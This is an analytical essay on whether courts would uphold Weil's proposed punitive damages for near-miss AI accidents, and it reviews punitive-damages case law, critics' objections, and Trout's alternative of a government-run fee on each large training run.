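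Weil's formula is designed to reward research that lowers the risk of catastrophe. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that a developer that lowers this risk would owe less in punitive damages even if ordinary injuries stayed the same. A flat multiple would not provide that incentive, but courts are likely to uphold the resulting award.

A flat multiple also gives up most of the money. In the clinical trial, the developer would pay $40 million on top of the patients' compensation, or 2 percent of the $2 billion Weil would charge. Collecting the full amount would take a multiple of 201, and a court would have most of the same objections to that. A flat multiple makes more sense for products like self-driving cars, which have many ordinary accidents, than for an AI model that might have only one serious accident.

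### Letting the state collect a penalty

A state can also sue in its own name for civil penalties. It does not have to show that a particular plaintiff lost money, so there may be no compensatory damages and no ratio to calculate. The rule against punishing a defendant for harm to nonparties is less of an obstacle, because the state sues on behalf of the public.

New Mexico's case against Meta shows how large these penalties can get. The state sued in 2021, alleging that Facebook had misled users about who could see their data and how it handled harmful posts. On September 25, 2026, a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading. According to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026), the jury multiplied the statements by the number of people in the state who might have seen them. The result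 was 43,899,720 violations, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026).

State law allowed up to $5,000 for each violation, or about $219.5 billion. On October 21 Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. New Mexico had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion. Meta, which said the state had proved no harm, proposed between $345 million and $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*.

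*Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty in New Mexico* (Vanian, 2026) quotes a passage in which the judge relied on the number of willful violations, how long they went on, the size of the audience and the involvement of senior leaders. He did not compare the penalty with anyone's losses. Interest on the penalty runs at 15 percent a year, or $3.75 billion in the first year.

The penalty may be reduced or overturned on appeal. In October Meta said it was confident of winning on appeal, and lawyers expected the company to challenge both the verdict and the amount. Meta had already argued that a penalty in the billions could violate due process and the ban on excessive fines. The ban is clearly relevant because the state brought the case and would keep the money.

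Law professors told Knauth and Novak Jones that Meta had a strong case for a reduction. Peter Ormerod thought the weakest point was counting a violation without proof that anyone had seen the statement or relied on it. Eric Goldman saw a lot of double counting and asked, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" The state has 1.4 million active Facebook users, so the jury's figure comes to about 31 violations per user. But Daryl Lim pointed out that the penalty's size alone does not make it unlawful, since the statute allows a penalty for each willful violation.

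A legislature could write a similar law for catastrophic AI risk and count each person endangered as one violation, but it would need to set the penalty very carefully. In the clinical trial example, if the catastrophe threatened all 340 million Americans equally, the expected harm would be about $6 per person, or about $12 million for New Mexico's 2.1 million people. At $5,000 per person, the state could demand $10.5 billion, more than five times the expected harm to the whole country. A company could fairly call that excessive, even though it had known the penalty in advance.

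Existing consumer protection laws are a poor substitute because they usually punish what a company says about its product. A developer that falsely promised its system was safe could face a huge penalty if millions of people might have seen the promise, regardless of how dangerous the system was. A developer that released the same system and said nothing might owe much less. Large penalties for misleading statements could therefore make developers more careful about their publicity but not about their models.

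## How have reviewing courts treated very large awards?

Critics of Weil's proposal are probably right that courts would cut the awards. When a plaintiff has suffered more than a few thousand dollars of harm, reviewing courts seldom allow punitive damages far above ten times that harm. In Weil's clinical trial example, the punitive damages would need to be 200 times the harm.

Large awards would still have value if courts reduced them. At nine times compensatory damages, the developer would owe $90 million in punitive damages, and even a one-in-ten chance that a court upheld the full $2 billion would triple the amount it should expect to pay.

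### What do the critics predict?

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) contains the most direct objection. Trout calls Weil's plan an "unprecedented application of punitive damages" that may violate due process and would require a major change across all of tort law. Trout cites Weil's own article on the due process point, so they agree that there is a problem.

Trout's other objections are practical. Accidents that reliably indicate a catastrophic danger may be hard to find, and courts would estimate the connection ad hoc, with results that varied widely from case to case. Developers would then get only a noisy signal about which dangers to reduce, and might decide that "powerful legal teams" are a safer investment than precautions. In the clinical trial example, lawyers who got a $2 billion award cut to nine times the compensatory damages would save the developer $1.91 billion.

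Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, write more generally that judges sometimes find ways to limit a company's liability for large-scale harm because "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability seems unfair or bad for society. They are discussing harm that has happened, and a judge with those worries would presumably worry more about liability for a disaster that hasn't. Van der Merwe et al. would probably prefer regulation to tort law if they had to choose, but they would use liability to fill the gap until regulation exists and to supplement it afterward.

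None of these critics predicts how far a court would cut a punitive award in a near-miss case. Weil accepts much of the concern. He told the AXRP podcast that judges would apply the due process limits and juries would have to work within them. He expects more from legislatures than from courts acting alone.

### Trout's alternative: a fee for each training run

Trout proposes charging developers for the risk before anything goes wrong. Developers who train models using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join a government insurance program and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey.

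In the clinical trial example, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $2 billion, the same as Weil's award, but the developer would owe it whether or not a near miss happened. The *Gore* guideposts shouldn't apply, because nobody would be awarding punitive damages. For extinction, the program would in effect be a tax, since no government would be left to pay claims.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards people for giving answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, someone who expects most others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too. Developers would still have an obvious reason to understate the risk. One of Trout's solutions is to ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Developers could all lower their fees by agreeing to understate the risk, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors'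 fees.

Trout would use some of the money to match what developers spend on safety research, giving more public money to projects that many developers support. Trout acknowledges that the survey method and the matching system need more testing.

The fee might not reward careful developers very well. Trout criticizes the fees that the United States charged nuclear power plants because they depended only on each plant's maximum output, which gave operators no reason to take other precautions. But Trout also recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and the paper's sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for any AI trained with a given amount of it. Unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions, a careful developer and a careless one could pay the same fee. Weil's award would at least depend on evidence about the particular system that failed.

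### How often do courts cut high ratios?

Most punitive awards are too small relative to the harm to raise a constitutional problem. *Trial Trends and Implications for the Civil Justice System*, which uses three surveys of state courts, reports that the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was 2 to 1 or less in nearly 80 percent of 598 cases with punitive damages. When the ratio was above 10 to 1, the median compensatory award was $4,260.

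Eisenberg and Heise (2011), in *Judge‐Jury Difference in Punitive Damages Awards*, analyzed thousands of trials from four surveys covering more than a decade. Punitive awards rose with compensatory awards, and the relationship changed little over time. In the 2005 data, judges and juries differed for the first time in how they related the two amounts. Eisenberg and Heise doubt that *Campbell* caused the difference and think it more likely came from which cases went to judges and which to juries.

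These are trial awards, so they don't show what happened on appeal. But they suggest that $2 billion in punitive damages for $10 million of harm would be very unusual even at trial.

In *Exxon*, the Supreme Court relied on ratios from an article by Eisenberg and colleagues to argue that punitive damages were too unpredictable. Eisenberg, Heise and Wells replied in *Variability in Punitive Damages* (2010) that their data did not support that concern or the wide use of the Court's limiting ratio. This gives the justices a reason to reconsider whether the Court's limits were necessary, but lower courts have to apply them in the meantime.

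*State Farm at Three*, by Goldman and Levin, provides the best evidence on how courts review punitive awards. It examines 199 decisions issued between *Campbell* and April 2006 in which a party argued that an award was unconstitutionally large. Goldman and Levin were both defense lawyers at the firm that had represented BMW in *Gore*, and they wanted courts to be stricter.

In 40 of the decisions, the compensatory damages were below $25,000. Courts allowed a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of at least ten to one in 24 of these, sometimes after reducing the jury's award. All but one of the 24 involved compensatory damages of $12,000 or less.

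Plaintiffs did much worse when the harm was between $100,000 and $499,999. Only 4 of 67 decisions upheld a ratio in the double or triple digits. This slightly understates their chances, because only about 15 of the awards had ratios that high to begin with, and roughly a quarter of those stayed in that range. But at least two of the four upheld ratios were only 10 or 11 to 1.

The harm to each patient in Weil's clinical trial is at the bottom of this range, and the group's total is far above it. Goldman and Levin also mention a case in which a trial judge relied on Posner's bedbug opinion to uphold punitive damages of more than 108 times the compensatory damages, which totaled $526,336, but an appeals court reversed the ruling.

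### Do lower courts resist the limits?

Hines (2013), in *Marching to a Different Drummer*, examined more than 500 opinions from the decade after *Campbell* and found almost no sign that state judges ignored limits they disliked. Some judges complained that the guideposts were vague, and many found the comparison with civil penalties unhelpful, but they nearly always applied the tests anyway.

The exceptions were the state supreme courts in *Gore*, *Campbell* and the Oregon tobacco case, which each rejected some part of the Supreme Court's reasoning after it sent their cases back. During the last Oregon appeal, Justice David Souter asked whether there was any way to guard against "a bad-faith response" to the Court's decisions.

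State supreme courts have this freedom partly because the U.S. Supreme Court rarely reviews the same award twice. In *Campbell*, it suggested that the limit was probably one to one, then refused to review Utah's later award of nine to one. A state supreme court that liked Weil's proposal might therefore uphold a ratio somewhat above the usual range without being reversed. But the U.S. Supreme Court would have a much stronger reason to take a case again over a $2 billion award than it had over the $9 million in *Campbell*.

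*Constitutional Constraints on Punitive Damages* (Hines and Hines, 2015) used a sample of 507 cases from the same period to test whether the guideposts had made awards more predictable. Courts across the country followed much the same process, but it was less clear that the results had become more consistent. A developer can therefore predict which tests a court will apply more easily than the size of the award.

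The overall rate at which courts reduce punitive awards is weak evidence of how they would treat an award of 200 to 1. *Unfinished Business* (Tager, Nemetz and Longoria-Green, 2023) cites a study of 318 federal appellate decisions from 2004 to 2012, which found that courts had reduced only 21 percent of punitive awards. This seems to contradict the critics, but if most of those awards had low ratios, as most awards in the state surveys did, courts had no constitutional reason to cut them.

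The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute published *Unfinished Business* to argue for tighter limits on punitive damages. Yet *Unfinished Business* says that the ratio guidepost "has largely resolved the issue" of awards tens or hundreds of times the compensatory damages. That is good evidence for the critics, because the institute has a reason to emphasize large awards that survive.

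Tager and colleagues also explain that a reduced award may still be large because judges usually cut an excessive award to the highest amount they think the Constitution allows, even if they would have chosen less themselves. In a Kentucky case about a tax shelter, for example, the state's supreme court restored $80 million in punitive damages on top of about $20 million in compensatory damages.

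### What if the accident could have been much worse?

Some courts have upheld punitive awards many times larger than the plaintiff's loss because the defendant's conduct could have caused much more harm. Goldman and Levin describe a Wisconsin case in which a drunk driver caused only $2,000 of harm and an appeals court upheld $225,000 in punitive damages, more than 112 times as much. The judges thought that without the plaintiff's "good luck," the ratio would have been 1 to 1 or 2 to 1. In Missouri, a man who bought a defective truck kept a $500,000 punitive award, 27 times his loss, because the truck was a serious safety risk.

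Other courts have been less generous. In Texas, an injured motocross rider argued that his $75,000 award should stand because he could have been hurt more badly, as another rider had been, but the court did not accept that reason. Goldman and Levin think the Texas court was right, since almost anyone with a real injury could say they might have died.

The successful plaintiffs had been in danger themselves, and none of these awards was more than $500,000. The awards would help Weil's patients only with the danger from the drug.

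The New Orleans train fire led to a much larger near-miss award, which Tager and colleagues list at $850 million after the court reduced it. But the case predates both *Campbell* and the rule against punishing harm to nonparties.

### From the verdict to the final figure

A verdict against Monsanto may be the closest match for Weil's $2 billion. In 2019, a California jury found that the company's Roundup weedkiller had caused the cancers of a married couple, Alva and Alberta Pilliod. It awarded them $55 million in compensatory damages and $2 billion in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the compensatory damages to about $17 million and the punitive damages to about $69 million, a ratio of four to one. A state appeals court upheld those amounts in 2021.

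In both the Pilliods' case and Weil's example, the jury awards $2 billion and the plaintiffs' harm is in the low tens of millions. The Pilliods had also suffered serious physical harm, since they had cancer. They kept about 3.5 percent of the jury's punitive award.

In another California case, a jury in 2002 awarded Betty Bullock, a smoker with lung cancer, $850,000 in compensatory damages and $28 billion in punitive damages against Philip Morris. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $28 million. An appeals court then ordered a new trial on the amount, because the judge had not properly told the jury to avoid punishing the company for harming other smokers. The second jury awarded $13.8 million, and in 2011 the appeals court upheld that award, which was about 16 times the compensatory damages.

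*Bullock* shows that a court can allow a ratio above nine to one even when the compensatory damages are several hundred thousand dollars. But the court allowed 16 to 1 only because the defendant had spent years deceiving people about a deadly product, and that ratio is less than a tenth of what Weil's proposal requires.

A smaller case against Ford involved an idea close to Weil's. Ford had resold a car without disclosing its history of transmission repairs, and the jury awarded $17,811.60 in compensatory damages and $10 million in punitive damages. As Goldman and Levin recount, the California Supreme Court refused to justify the $10 million as a way of taking back Ford's profits from other customers, because those customers could sue too and Ford might pay twice. The final punitive award was $175,000, more than three times what the court of appeal had first allowed, because Ford was a repeat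 offender.

| Case | Jury's punitive award | Final punitive award | Share that survived | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gore* | $4 million | $50,000 | 1.3% | 12.5 to 1 |
| *Campbell* | $145 million | $9 million | 6.2% | 9 to 1 |
| *Exxon* | $5 billion | $507.5 million | 10% | 1 to 1 |
| The Oregon tobacco case | $79.5 million | $79.5 million | 100% | 97 to 1 |
| *Bullock* | $28 billion | $13.8 million, from a second jury | 0.05% | 16 to 1 |
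| *Pilliod* | $2 billion | about $69 million | 3.5% | 4 to 1 |
| The Ford repair case | $10 million | $175,000 | 1.8% | 9.8 to 1 |

The table lists well-known cases, not a random sample, so its percentages don't show how a typical award would fare. But every jury award in it above $100 million lost roughly 90 percent or more of its value.

Serious injury doesn't guarantee a high ratio either. In a case against Chrysler, a driver died partly because of a badly designed truck door and partly because he wasn't wearing a seat belt. The jury awarded $3 million in punitive damages, about six times the compensatory damages. A federal appeals court cut the punitive award to $471,258, equal to the compensatory damages.

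Courts are more tolerant of very high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages when the compensatory damages are small. AT&T took part in an illegal gambling scheme that cost one customer $115.05, and a federal appeals court allowed $250,000 in punitive damages, more than 2,000 times the loss. Another federal appeals court allowed $600,000 in punitive damages to a casino customer who had received $279.50 in compensatory damages for a false arrest. These cases give Weil little support when the compensatory damages are $10 million.

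Rustad (2005), in *Happy No More*, objects that the Supreme Court has reduced punitive damages to a punishment for one plaintiff's injury, when states had long used them to control corporate misconduct more broadly. In *Campbell*, for example, Utah's supreme court believed it had to set aside the state's own standards, which allowed it to consider a defendant's wealth. Weil's proposal depends on the broader purpose that Rustad defends. If Rustad is right about the Court's direction, the critics' prediction is more likely to come true.

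### Tesla and Liberty Mutual

No court has yet reviewed a punitive award for an AI catastrophe that didn't happen. A recent verdict against Tesla is closer than most, because it concerned software that partly drives a car. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, made Tesla responsible for a third of that, or about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages.

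The punitive award against Tesla was a little under five times the company's share of the compensatory damages, and less than twice the total. A plaintiff can therefore win a very large sum from a technology company without exceeding the single-digit limit, if the injuries are severe enough. But the award was for a crash that killed someone, and its ratio is too low to show how a court would treat a ratio of 200 to 1.

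A Massachusetts judge recently refused to reduce an award she thought was far too large. Simpson (2026), in *Law Restricts Her From Reducing ‘Excessive’ $91M Injured Worker Award, Judge Finds*, describes the case of John Rooney, a mason badly hurt in a fall from scaffolding. A jury awarded him $26.6 million in 2021, and interest raised the judgment to $45.49 million.

Justice Debra Squires-Lee found that Liberty Mutual's companies had willfully failed to investigate Rooney's claim and make him a reasonable offer. State law required her to at least double the judgment, which brought it to about $91 million. In August 2026 she called the award "grossly excessive" but said the statute and earlier decisions required it.

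This supports the idea that a legislature can protect an award that a judge would otherwise cut. But the statute set a low multiple, and Squires-Lee, who expected an appeal, suggested that Liberty Mutual had hurt itself by not arguing that such a large award raised constitutional issues. An AI developer facing $2 billion in punitive damages would almost certainly make that argument.

### How much of the $2 billion would survive?

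The table applies several possible outcomes to Weil's clinical trial. The last column is the sum of the punitive damages, the patients' $10 million in compensation, and the $200 million that a developer with $100 billion in assets and insurance would expect to lose from the catastrophe itself. It assumes that the patients are certain to be injured unless the developer takes a precaution.

| Outcome on review | Punitive damages | Share of $2 billion | Expected cost of taking no precaution |
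|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1, as in *Exxon* | $10 million | 0.5% | $220 million |
| 4 to 1, as in *Pilliod* | $40 million | 2% | $250 million |
| 9 to 1, as in *Campbell* | $90 million | 4.5% | $300 million |
| 16 to 1, as in *Bullock* | $160 million | 8% | $370 million |
| A 10% chance of the full award, otherwise 9 to 1 | $281 million on average | 14% | $491 million |

A court might well limit punitive damages to the same $10 million awarded in compensatory damages, since that is already a substantial sum. The Seventh Circuit applied this one-to-one limit in Epic's case against Tata, where the compensatory award was much larger.

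The figure in the last row comes from

(0.10 × $2 billion) + (0.90 × $90 million) = $281 million

Suppose a $500 million precaution would prevent both the injuries and the catastrophe. The developer would reject it in every row, although in the last row rejecting it would save only $9 million. If the chance of the full award surviving rose to about 10.5 percent, the precaution would be worth buying. So a small change in how courts treat these awards could sometimes make a large difference to safety.

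The 10 percent figure is an assumption, and probably a generous one for a court acting without a statute. In Goldman and Levin's sample, roughly a quarter of the high-ratio awards in the $100,000 to $499,999 range survived, but at least half of those were barely above ten to one. A statute that specified what developers would owe could improve the odds considerably.

The near miss itself may also be unlikely. If only one release in ten led to the injuries, the expected cost in the last row would fall from $491 million to about $229 million.

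Most cases would probably never reach an appeals court. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, so published decisions leave out most of what companies pay. If both sides accepted the 10 percent estimate, the patients' claims would be worth about $291 million on average, including compensation. A cautious developer might pay more to avoid the risk of owing $2 billion. The patients might accept less, because a nine-to-one award would give each of them $1 million in total and an appeal could delay payment for years.

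Even a reduced award could therefore lead developers to buy fairly cheap precautions. But a nine-to-one award, like a flat multiple of ordinary losses, would not reward a developer for lowering the catastrophic risk alone. With a 10 percent chance of the full award, halving that risk would save the developer $100 million in expected punitive damages, compared with $1 billion under Weil's formula.
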